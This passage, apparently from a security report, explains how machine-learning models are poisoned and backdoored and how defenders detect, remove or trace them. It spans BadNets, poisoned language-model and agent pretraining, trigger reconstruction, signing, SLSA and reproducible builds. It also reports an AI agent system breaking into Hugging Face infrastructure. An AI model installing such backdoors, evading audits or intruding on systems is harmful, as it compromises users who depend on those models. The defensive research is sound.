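These cases show that scanners miss some malicious files, but they don't establish a miss rate, which would require knowing the total number of malicious files. In an earlier case, from 2024, JFrog found roughly 100 models that performed hidden actions, none of which Hugging Face had detected. Most appeared to be harmless demonstrations by researchers or curious users, according to HITB's *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (2024).

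### Why most alarms are false

Even a scanner that misses nothing can produce a very long list of false alarms when malicious files are rare. Faisal reports that 226,310 of the repositories in Malspark's scan contained GGUF files. Suppose that five of these are malicious, and that a hypothetical scanner catches all five but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the clean ones:

false alarms = 0.01 × (226,310 − 5) ≈ 2,263

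share of alarms that are real = 5 / (5 + 2,263) ≈ 0.2%

An analyst would have to check about 450 alarms to find each malicious model. At half an hour per alarm, checking the whole list would take more than 1,100 hours. For half of the alarms to be real, the scanner could flag only five clean repositories, or about one in 45,000.

A rate of around 1 per cent is plausible. The Next Web (2026) reports that the security company Protect AI scanned more than four million models for Hugging Face and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them, or about 1.3 per cent. Some of these models may well be malicious, but others may use pickle in a risky but innocent way, so the scan doesn't establish how many were attacks.

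Five is a lower bound on the number of malicious models. The scan covered public repositories on one day, so it left out private ones and any that Hugging Face had already removed, such as the 13 from JFrog's report. It could find only the kinds of tampering it checked for. Düzgün demonstrated other hiding places in a laboratory, and there may be more that nobody has described. A scan of templates and leftover data also can't detect a backdoor in the weights.

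Even if the true figure were 50 and the scanner caught them all, only about 2 per cent of its alarms would be real. A second scanner could shorten the list, but only if it makes different mistakes. If both flag an unusual but harmless template, that false alarm stays on the list.

False alarms are a much smaller problem for a company than for a hub. Hugging Face can't reasonably remove thousands of harmless models. If the hypothetical runway company considered 20 backbones, a scanner with the same 1 per cent error rate would have about an 18 per cent chance of wrongly flagging at least one. The company could reject any flagged backbones and choose from the rest.

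## Poisoned data and backdoored weights

A model with no malicious code can still be dangerous, because its weights determine what it does. Suppose the hypothetical runway company downloads a backbone as a safetensors file from a repository with no custom code. Scanners for model files would correctly find no malicious code, but the backbone could still have learned to misread any picture that contains a white cross.

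An attacker can corrupt a model by poisoning its training data or tampering with its weights. To poison data, the attacker plants examples in a training set and waits for an honest developer to train on them, which requires no access to the developer's machines. To tamper with weights, the attacker must control a checkpoint, either by training and publishing a bad one or by editing the weights of a model someone else trained. Both methods can produce a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger.

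Ordinary training is enough to install one. If a share p of the examples is poisoned, the average error that training reduces is

L(w) = (1 − p) × L_clean(w) + p × L_poison(w)

A large network usually has enough weights to learn both the right answers for ordinary inputs and the attacker's answers for inputs with the trigger, so its score on an ordinary test hardly changes.

### The stop-sign experiment

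The usual starting point is the traffic-sign experiment by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg in *BadNets* (2017). They used a network that finds US traffic signs in photographs and classifies them as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. They copied some of the training pictures, pasted an image about the size of a sticky note near the bottom of each sign, labelled the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs, and added the copies to the training data. They made a separate version of the network for each of three pasted images: a yellow square, a bomb and a flower.

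The three networks scored between 87.1 and 90.2 per cent on ordinary signs, compared with 90.0 per cent for a clean network. All three misclassified more than 90 per cent of the stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow note stuck to it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence.

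They then asked what happens when a user downloads such a network and adapts it to Swedish signs. The user keeps the convolutional layers, which pick out shapes and colours, and retrains only the final layers on clean Swedish photographs.

| Network tested on Swedish signs | Accuracy on ordinary signs | Accuracy on signs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Built on an honest US network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
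| Built on a backdoored US network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| The same, strengthened 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| The same, strengthened 100 times | 59.4% | 30.8% |

The trigger lowered the clean network's accuracy by 2.5 percentage points and the backdoored network's by 13.3, so part of the backdoor survived retraining. The user had not retrained the last convolutional layer, where Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons that responded only to the trigger. The researchers strengthened the backdoor by multiplying the weights leading into those neurons, adding weight tampering to data poisoning. This also lowered accuracy on ordinary signs, but a user would notice only with a clean network for comparison.

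### From a backbone to the aircraft

The hypothetical runway detector could inherit a backdoor in much the same way. Suppose a few neurons in its backbone activate only when an image contains a white cross. None of the company's runway photographs contains one, so those neurons stay inactive throughout fine-tuning. The error doesn't depend on the weights connected to an inactive neuron, so their slope ∇L(w) is zero and training doesn't change them. Quantisation rounds them slightly, and the compiler copies the result into the flight code. The company's test photographs contain no crosses either, so the detector passes its tests.

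The laboratory's attacker may have known nothing about runways, though. In that case, a cross painted beside the runway would probably make the detector err unpredictably, as the sticker did with the Swedish signs. An attacker who wanted a particular error would do better to poison the training photographs. A dishonest supplier could include pictures with a cross and label the runway thirty metres to the left of its true position. The company would then train the detector to make that mistake when a cross is present.

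### How much poison it takes

Early studies measured poison as a share of the dataset. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) attacked models that learn from captioned pictures, using datasets of 3 million and 15 million examples from the internet. Poisoning about 0.01 per cent of the data, or 300 pictures in the smaller set, was enough to plant a backdoor. None of the poisoned models scored significantly lower on ordinary tests.

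According to *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023), an attacker could have poisoned 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two lists of links to captioned web images, for $60. After a curator has checked the links, an attacker can buy web addresses that have lapsed and replace the images before developers download them. A related attack targets datasets built from regular snapshots of sites such as Wikipedia, where a malicious edit only has to survive until the snapshot.

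Curators can defend against changed links by publishing a hash of every picture, though this also rejects pictures that a website has merely resized. To protect snapshots, they can copy the pages in a random order or wait long enough for moderators to undo bad edits.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the training data. If attackers had to poison a fixed share, such as 0.1 per cent, they would need to plant an enormous amount of text to affect a very large model. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each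 dataset. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference in attacks that fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests containing a trigger. Larger models may need no more poisoned documents because they learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution.

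Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and an attacker would gain little from it except disruption. Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

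### What the 2026 studies add

A harder behaviour seems to need much more poisoned data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to make an AI agent download and run an attacker's program. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of a dataset of 100 billion tokens (word fragments), then trained each model in three further stages on clean data. One trigger was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in an innocent user's request.

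| Parameters | Success with a file path | Success with a rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The researchers ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the agent issued the command at least once, so the rates for a single attempt are lower. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued it, and they scored about as well as clean agents on ordinary tasks. Documents that stated the rule in plain prose worked far better than imitation conversations, with success rates of 92.7 per cent and 3.2 per cent respectively for the largest model with the file-path trigger. Plain prose is also harder to filter out.

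In these experiments, 0.1 per cent was about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, still ten times the number that reliably produced gibberish, the largest model issued the command on only 1.4 per cent of prompts with the rare string. The exact figure is unreliable because it comes from a single training run, and a run with 20 times as much poison was slightly less effective. The team also trained every model on the same amount of text, so they didn't test whether the number needed stays constant as datasets grow.

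Larger models don't always retain more of the effect of poisoning after fine-tuning. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) planted comments in public discussions to make models favour one of two named things. About 40 per cent of the effect remained after fine-tuning in the smallest model (65 million parameters), compared with less than 15 per cent in models of 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The difference from the agent experiments may be due to the type of behaviour, since fine-tuning could easily affect a general preference but may never affect a response to a rare trigger.

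The share of poisoned data still matters for other kinds of damage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures how much worse a model gets at predicting clean text when a share ε of its training data is corrupt. The loss of quality roughly follows

Δ(ε) ≈ C × εᵃ

where C and a depend on the model and on how far training has progressed. An attacker who wants to make a model worse in general therefore can't rely on a few hundred documents, as one who wants a simple backdoor may be able to.

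### Filtering the data

Someone with the training data can look for poisoned examples before training starts, for example by searching for outliers. A program turns each example into a list of numbers, so that similar examples lie close together, and flags those whose surroundings look unusual. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) applies three versions of this method to captioned pictures. The method suits pictures that share an odd patch, but it may miss a well-written document that states a false rule.

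A language model can also read the examples and rate how suspicious they are. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports a test of this method. When 12.5 per cent of the data was poisoned, seven examples got the highest rating, and five of them were poisoned. At 3.125 per cent, three got the highest rating, and one was poisoned. These numbers are tiny, but precision should fall as poison gets rarer, for the same reason that most alarms about model files are false. Poison in a pretraining dataset can be thousands of times rarer than in this test.

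People can also inspect a random sample. If a fraction p of the examples is poisoned and an inspector looks at k of them, the chance of seeing at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose one in 10,000 of the hypothetical company's photographs is poisoned (p = 0.0001). An inspector who recognises every poisoned photograph has about a 9.5 per cent chance of finding one among 1,000 photographs, and about a 95 per cent chance among 30,000. An inspector who recognises only half of them would need to inspect about 60,000 for the same 95 per cent chance. A cross beside a runway is easy to see but may not look suspicious, and a label thirty metres off is hard to notice without measuring.

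For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one poisoned item, the number to inspect at random, k, is roughly 3/p, where p is the fraction poisoned. In the largest models that Souly and colleagues trained, p was about 0.0000016 if the poisoned documents were of typical length, so an inspector would have to read nearly 1.9 million documents. At a minute each, that would take more than 31,000 hours. Random inspection is therefore realistic for a company's own photographs but not for a large language model's training text.

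### Reconstructing a trigger

A company that downloads a backbone usually doesn't have its training data, but if it has the weights, it can search for a backdoor trigger. For an image classifier, a program searches for the smallest patch that pushes almost any picture towards the same wrong answer. It starts with a random patch and adjusts it step by step, as training adjusts weights. Getting a classifier to put almost any picture in the same wrong class usually takes large changes, so a tiny patch that does this suggests a backdoor.

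From 2020, the US intelligence research agency IARPA paid teams to develop methods like this in a programme called TrojAI. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call trigger reconstruction arguably the programme's most successful approach, though it takes a lot of computing. They also found that models that nobody had tampered with often contain "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts learned from the data. For example, a model whose training images show cows only on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow. A search may find a patch that exploits such a shortcut, and the company then has to decide whether somebody planted the shortcut. The answer may not matter much for safety, because an attacker can exploit a natural trojan as well as a planted one.

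Language models need a different search because words can't be adjusted by tiny amounts. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the research behind a scanner for models with published weights. The Hacker News (2026) explains that the scanner first gets the model to reproduce text it has memorised, which may include some of the poisoned data. It then picks out suspicious phrases, scores them by their effect on the model's outputs and internal attention patterns, and lists the most likely triggers. It can't be used on proprietary models whose files are secret.

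*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. For backdoors that make a model write insecure code, where the output varies, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models.

Finding no false alarms in 13 clean models is only weak evidence that the scanner's false-alarm rate is low. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing none in n clean models is (1 − f)ⁿ. With n = 13, this chance stays above 5 per cent until f reaches about 21 per cent. A company screening hundreds of models would need a much larger test before it could rely on the scanner.

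A reconstructed trigger may also differ from the one the attacker planted. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could set off the backdoors it studied. Such backdoors are easier to find, but blocking a single word won't disable them. In the language-switching experiment by Souly and colleagues, however, triggers that looked similar to the planted one mostly had no effect.

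### Looking at weights and activations

Statistical tests on the weights are faster than searching for a trigger because they don't require running the model. Reese and colleagues report that these tests work best on small models when clean models are available for comparison, and much less well on large ones. An image model for an aircraft would be fairly small, so this limit may matter less to the hypothetical company than to users of large language models.

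Differences in ordinary training can also cause false alarms. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares how fine-tuning changed a model's weights with how it changed those of clean models. The original test wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained with smaller steps than the rest. After the researchers rescaled the changes to a common size, the test flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in that run. But six models is a very small sample, and another unusual but legitimate training method could cause a new kind of false alarm.

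Activations are the numbers that a network computes between input and output. A probe is a simple formula that takes a weighted sum of activations and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes with an AUROC above 99 per cent on language models with planted backdoors. A probe with that score ranks a randomly chosen triggered input above a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99 per cent of the time. AUROC doesn't measure the false-alarm rate, which depends on where the operator sets the threshold.

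A probe needs access to the model's internals while the model runs, and it can detect a trigger only when the input contains one. It can therefore protect a system in use, but may find nothing in earlier testing if the test inputs lack the trigger. If a probe detected a trigger in the hypothetical detector's input during a landing, the aircraft would need another way to find the runway.

An engineer who finds the activations that respond to a backdoor's trigger may still not know how to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied two language models that switched to French or German when a prompt contained a trigger. It separated the models' activations into simpler features, some of which distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But those features didn't necessarily control the switch, and stopping it required suppressing features elsewhere in the network.

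Activations can also give a hint about an unknown trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model that repeats an insult when a prompt begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The method's top suggestions were phrases about deployment. None of them set off the backdoor, but an analyst would still have known what subject to investigate.

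### Testing behaviour

Anyone who can run a model can test its behaviour, even if its owner keeps the weights secret, but backdoors evade this check more easily than any other. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* tested five detection techniques that used only the models' answers. Under the right conditions, the models showed the hidden behaviour 55.5 to 64.5 per cent of the time, but none of the techniques had a detection rate above 3.3 per cent.

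Adding more ordinary test images won't expose a backdoor if none of them contains the trigger. The hypothetical company could add images with marks that someone could realistically paint or place near a runway, such as crosses, arrows and coloured squares. These would test for the cruder attacks, and might also reveal shortcuts the model learned without an attacker's involvement.

Operators can also watch for odd behaviour while a system is in use. Some services speed up a large language model by having a small one draft the next few words, which the large one accepts or rejects. *SpecGuard* (2026) treats an unusually low acceptance rate as a sign that the large model's output is departing from the small one's predictions. In its main experiments, the method mistook at most 0.3 per cent of requests containing a backdoor trigger for clean ones. False alarms came mostly from short answers.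 The method can fail if both models have the same backdoor, because the small model's drafts would then match the large model's output. The two models should therefore not be derived from the same poisoned model.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Better tools would not find every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some are undetectable, meaning no program could tell the backdoored model from a clean one in a practical amount of time. Their two main results make different assumptions about what the defender can see.

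An attacker can use digital signatures to hide a backdoor in any model from a defender who can only run it. The backdoored model gives the same answer as the original model unless the input contains a valid signature, in which case it gives the attacker's answer. The attacker has the private key and can hide a signature in the fine details of a picture. As long as the signature scheme is secure, a tester without the key can't produce a valid signature and so never triggers the backdoor. A defender who could inspect the model might still notice the part that checks signatures.

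The other result applies even when the defender has everything, including the weights and the training data. It covers certain learning methods that begin by drawing random numbers and produce simpler models than the deep networks in most products. The attacker follows the prescribed method on the prescribed data but draws the numbers from a rigged source. To tell these numbers from honest random ones, the defender would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is too hard. Even a true record of the backbone's data and training method would therefore not let the hypothetical company completely rule out a backdoor.

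Attackers who can only poison data are more limited, according to Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. Let S be the attacker's set of examples, each labelled as containing the trigger or not. Training on S produces a model that recognises the trigger, so the training procedure is itself a way of learning the trigger from examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and get

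h(x) = 1 if the model trained on those examples misbehaves on x, and 0 otherwise

which recognises the trigger about as accurately as the attacker's model does. If the trigger is too hard for the defender to learn in this way, it is also too hard for the attacker to install. In experiments on four language models, Kaneko found no backdoor that worked for the attacker and could not be reconstructed.

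This result doesn't contradict the 2022 proof, because there the attacker controls the random numbers or the model itself. The result assumes that the attacker's secret enters training only through the labels, and that the defender already has many examples of inputs that do and don't set off the backdoor. A company that has never seen its model misbehave has no examples of the trigger, so the result is most useful after an incident, when investigators have collected some.

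### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender might avoid having to detect backdoors by cleaning every model. Further training on clean data is the simplest method, but the agent backdoors survived it. Pruning removes neurons that seem to serve only the backdoor, like those in the traffic-sign network. Some specialised training methods also weaken backdoors, even when the defender doesn't know the trigger. Reese and colleagues still consider complete removal unsolved, because defenders can't be sure that nothing is left.

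A proof of removal is possible for some tasks. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, showed how to neutralise even undetectable backdoors by running the model on disguised inputs. Suppose the right answers follow a linear rule, so that f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r) for any x and r. To find f(x), a defender picks r at random, asks the model about x + r and about r, and subtracts:

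f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

The model never receives x itself, so a trigger in x has no effect. The model may be wrong on some inputs, so the defender repeats the query with different random values and combines the answers. The defender doesn't need the weights or any knowledge of the backdoor.

The method works only when the right answers follow a known mathematical pattern. No such pattern is known for finding runways in photographs. Adding random numbers to a picture of a runway produces noise, and no subtraction will recover the runway's position. Comparing the hypothetical detector's output with another instrument's remains the more practical protection.

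### Evidence from outside laboratories

Nearly all of this evidence comes from backdoors that researchers planted in their own models. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. Government agencies have since said that attackers are poisoning training data, but public accounts rarely show what the attackers changed or whether it worked. The malicious models found on Hugging Face in 2026 used programs and chat templates. Those methods are easier than training a backdoor into the weights, and they give an attacker control of a computer straight away.

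The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that such attacks are rare. A backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears, and most users cannot check for one. If a poisoned model did fail in use, its owner might well mistake the failure for an ordinary error.

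## Checking where a component came from

A company that can't rule out a backdoor by testing a model can at least check where the model came from. A hash is enough to confirm that the file is the one the publisher released, and a signature usually confirms who the publisher is. Confirming that the publisher made the file in the way they claim is much harder for a model than for ordinary software, because nobody can repeat most training runs exactly.

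### Signing a model

If a publisher signed only a model's weights, an intruder could still change the configuration file, chat template or Python code in the same folder. OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing the whole folder in April 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format. A publisher can use their own keys or a free service called Sigstore. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends the service, which works as follows:

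1. The tool hashes every file in the folder and lists the names and hashes in a manifest.
2. The publisher's account or training pipeline proves its identity to Sigstore, much as people log in to one website with an account from another. Sigstore returns a certificate, which is a signed statement that links a public key to that identity. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model.
3. The tool signs the manifest with the matching private key.
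4. Sigstore enters the signature and certificate in a public log, and returns a proof that the entry is there.
5. The publisher uploads the signature, certificate and proof along with the model.

A user's copy of the tool hashes the files again and compares the hashes with those in the manifest. It then checks the signature, the proof, and whether the certificate names the identity the user expected.

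The user has to supply that identity. The attackers behind the false OpenAI repository could have validly signed it under their own name. The check would then have failed for a user who entered OpenAI's identity, but passed for one who copied the identity from the attackers' page.

Short-lived certificates leave no permanent signing key to steal, whereas LiteLLM had tokens that attackers stole. An intruder who controls the publisher's account can still request a new certificate, which is one reason for the public log.

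### Transparency logs

A transparency log is a public list that its operator can only add to. The log entry for a model shows that it was signed while its short-lived certificate was still valid, so a user can check the signature years after the certificate expired.

The operator could try to remove or change an old entry. To make this detectable, a log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree. It hashes each entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair:

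parent = H(left child ∥ right child)

where ∥ means placing one string after the other. It repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. Changing any entry changes the root, so outsiders who have saved an earlier root can detect the change. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, and the user recomputes the root from them. That takes about log₂ n hashes for n entries, or only 30 for a log with a billion entries.

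The log makes signatures visible, so a company can detect a rogue employee releasing models as if the company had signed them, but only if it watches for entries in its own name. Sigstore slightly overstates the benefit when it says this monitoring means the employee can't release them, since the log doesn't block the release.

### How many models have signatures

The two available counts of signed commits (saved changes) on Hugging Face are old. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21 per cent. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) covered repositories with at least five commits. Of about 2.02 million commits to them in 2023, only 1,240 were signed, and Hugging Face marked 296 of those as verified, or about one in 6,800 of all the commits.

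Some of the unverified signatures may have been genuine. Hugging Face didn't publish its users' public keys, so the researchers had to rely on the site's label and couldn't find out why a signature had failed verification.

Maven Central requires signatures, and publishers signed 97.1 per cent of files there in the same year. Only 72.9 per cent of those signatures were valid, and most of the rest failed because keys had expired or were missing. The requirement evidently gets publishers to sign files without ensuring that they maintain their keys.

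Both counts predate the OpenSSF tool, which puts its signature in a separate file, so they don't measure how many publishers have adopted it. Some hubs have adopted it. NVIDIA signs each model version in its own catalogue, and OpenSSF worked with Google's Kaggle on a prototype that signs models automatically during upload. Automatic signing would probably cover far more models than asking each developer to sign their own. But if the hub holds the signing identity, an intruder who takes over the hub may be able to sign altered models.

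### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, an AI agent system broke into part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the intruder reached several internal clusters, a limited set of internal datasets, and several credentials used by the company's services. At that time, the company was still working out whether the intrusion had affected any customers' data. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its models had been involved (Fortune, 2026).

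After an intrusion, Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had altered the public models, datasets or demonstration apps on its site, and it verified that its own container images and published packages were clean. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that a later report found no unauthorised commit, container image or package in what the company shipped. He cautions that this doesn't show that the intruder lacked the access to make such changes.

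The wording for hosted models, "no evidence of tampering", is weaker than "verified clean". Most users had little other evidence to rely on, because they had no signature from the model's maker to check. Anyone who had recorded a model's hash before July could download the model again and compare the hashes.

A signature from the laboratory that made the model would have let users check where it came from even if the intruder had controlled the whole site. The intruder could have deleted the signature or offered an older signed version with a known fault, but couldn't have signed an altered model in the laboratory's name without getting into the laboratory's account. Hugging Face's commit signatures did not offer this protection at the time of the 2024 study, because users had to trust the site's own label.

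### Recording how someone made a file

A signature on a finished model doesn't cover how the publisher made it. For that, each step in the pipeline needs its own signed record. In-toto, an open framework for such records, starts with a plan in which the project's owner lists the steps and the key that may sign for each one. Whoever or whatever carries out a step then signs an attestation of the form

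attestation = Sign(step, H(inputs), command, H(outputs))

A verifier checks that the owner signed the plan, that the right key signed each attestation, and that no step is missing. It also checks that the files leaving one step have the same hashes as the files entering the next. If the hypothetical runway company's filtering step records one hash for the dataset it produces and the training step records a different hash for its input, the dataset must have changed in between.

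SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how far a buyer can trust such records. It has three levels for builds, above a level 0 that requires nothing:

| Level | What it requires | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The producer supplies a record of how they built the package | Honest mistakes, such as building from the wrong version of the source |
| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | Undetected changes to the package or its record after the build |
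| 3 | The service also isolates builds from each other and keeps its signing key out of their reach | A build step forging its own record, or one build tampering with another |

Each level includes the protections of the levels below it, but none rules out malicious source code or an intruder who controls the build service. Someone also has to compare the record with what they expected, since a genuine record may list the wrong source.

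Model signing already uses a small part of this. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the signing tool stores its manifest as an in-toto statement, but the manifest covers only the finished files. Sigstore describes trusted records of machine-learning workflows as a future step.

Cesarano and Monperrus argue that in-toto and SLSA can't represent models with several parents. That claim seems too strong, because an attestation can list any number of inputs. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, note that SLSA records already have general fields for inputs and build settings. They think quantisation needs rules that make particular entries compulsory.

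### Reproducible builds

With ordinary software, an independent party can check a build record without trusting whoever signed it by building the program again from the same source and comparing the hashes. If the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source and tools always give identical bytes, a mismatch shows that something went wrong in one of the two builds.

Many builds aren't reproducible, because the build tools insert the current time or the name of a folder, or process files in whatever order the disk returns them. Engineers can standardise these details, or record the build environment so that others can recreate it. Liu and Tsai cite a reproducibility rate of more than 96 per cent for the packages in one version of Debian, a widely used Linux system. Reaching that rate took about ten years of work.

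### Why two training runs differ

Training usually can't be repeated in this way because computers round numbers after each calculation, so the result depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4:

(1,000 + 4) + 4 → 1,000 + 4 → 1,000

1,000 + (4 + 4) → 1,000 + 8 → 1,010

Real computers keep more digits, but the same thing happens in the last few digits. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among thousands of small units and may add their results in the order they finish, which can change from run to run. A different processor, driver or library version may also do the same calculation differently. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so tiny differences grow over many steps.

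Cesarano and Monperrus's description of training as "inherently non-reproducible" is fair for a large model trained on many machines, but an engineer can often repeat a small run exactly. PyTorch has a setting that permits only repeatable operations, which usually slows training. With the same data order, random numbers, hardware and software versions, two runs can then match bit for bit. PyTorch's developers don't guarantee a match on other hardware or in later versions, so an outside checker would need a nearly identical machine.

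### A valid record of a poisoned training run

Suppose an intruder takes over the cluster where another laboratory trains the runway detector's backbone. The approved training program starts with the approved dataset, and the cluster records the hashes of both. As the program reads the data, the intruder's code mixes in mislabelled pictures that contain white crosses. When training ends, the cluster hashes the backdoored checkpoint and signs the record with its usual key.

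The runway company then checks the download. The signature is valid, the program and dataset are the approved ones, and the checkpoint matches its hash. The record's only error is that it omits the extra pictures, and the company can't detect that from the record.

An auditor could train the backbone again on a clean cluster and compare the checkpoints' hashes. But the hashes would almost certainly differ even if the laboratory had been honest, so a mismatch would be little evidence of tampering. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that SLSA and in-toto only move the problem, since users must trust the system that signs the file's record instead of the file itself. They discuss three ways to improve on this.

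### Rechecking every step except training

They consider it most practical to split the pipeline. Preparing data, converting file formats and quantising weights can all be made repeatable, so an independent party can rerun these steps and compare hashes. Only the training itself then depends on a signed record.

Liu and Tsai tested this idea on quantisation, which is often the work of a volunteer who had no part in training the model. They looked at the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, and 198 contained a suitable file. The original weights and any calibration data appeared to be available for 148 of these. But none of the 198 recorded the full build environment, such as the compiler and its settings, so by Liu and Tsai's standard nobody could verify any of them from the published information.

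They then tried to recreate eight files from four of the repositories, for models with 0.8 billion to 7 billion parameters. Following the model pages alone, they reproduced one. They reproduced seven on an ordinary PC processor once they had added two missing details:

- The exact number format of each group of weights. The publisher had kept some groups at higher precision than the name of the file suggested.
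- Whether the compiler had merged each multiplication with the addition after it. A merged operation rounds once instead of twice, which can change the stored weights.

The eighth file came from an older version of the software, and they never found the settings that had produced it.

Turning off merged operations made the outputs identical on the two types of processor in that test, for all four formats. It raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, from 10.744 to 10.750, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

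Calibration statistics were harder to reproduce. Quantisation tools often use statistics about which weights matter most, which publishers obtain by running the model on sample text. Liu and Tsai recalculated the statistics for one model from the same text and got slightly different values every time. Using their own values instead of the publisher's changed 141 of the model's 335 groups of weights. Publishers therefore need to release the actual statistics, with a hash.

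Repeating a step also can't reveal a problem in its input. An attacker can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision but badly once quantised. An honest repeat of the quantisation would reproduce the bad file exactly.

### Comparing repeated runs

If two honest runs can give different weights, a checker could test whether a difference is larger than honest variation would explain. This requires knowing how much honest runs vary, and an attacker may be able to keep their changes within that range.

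Liu and Tsai tried the method on quantised files made with different settings, which differ little unless someone tampers with them. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, changing the setting for merged operations altered about 0.22 per cent of the weights, most of them very slightly. Randomly changing a weight's stored value by one step typically had an effect about 20 times as large, so a statistical test could tell the two apart if there were enough changes. But a checker who didn't know the publisher's settings had to allow for more variation, so an attacker could make about two million random changes without failing the test.

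A careful attacker needs to change far fewer weights. Liu and Tsai made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" by adjusting only the weights for a single word. Every change was too small for their tests to detect. The attack worked on two of the three prompts they tried.

These were quantised files, and the differences between full training runs are probably much harder to judge, because training can change nearly every weight. Comparing test scores instead of weights doesn't help, because the backdoored traffic-sign networks scored about as well as the clean one on ordinary signs.

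Another option is to recheck individual training steps, before small differences grow. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a system in which fast but untrusted GPUs do most of the computation and a small trusted processor repeats a random sample of it. The trusted processor also keeps the weights and the random numbers. The system is meant to prove that training protected people's privacy, but a similar check could detect tampering.

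Rechecking a random sample of training steps can miss tampering that affects only a few of them, just as inspecting a sample of training photographs can miss a few poisoned ones. Suppose a training run has 100,000 steps and an intruder tampered with 1,000 of them. Repeating about 300 random steps gives a 95 per cent chance of hitting at least one. If the intruder tampered with only ten, the checker would have to repeat about 26,000 steps, more than a quarter of the training, for the same chance.

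### Training inside secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, so even an intruder who takes over the operating system can't read or change what happens inside. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how a customer can check such a system remotely. The main processor signs a measurement, or hash, of the software it loaded at launch, and the GPU signs its own report. The customer traces both signatures back to the manufacturers. The GPU releases the session keys only after the checks succeed.

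This would have stopped the intruder in the backbone example if their only way in was through the operating system. It wouldn't help if the approved training program had a flaw they could exploit, or if the dataset was already poisoned when the laboratory approved it. The customer also has to know what the correct measurement is.

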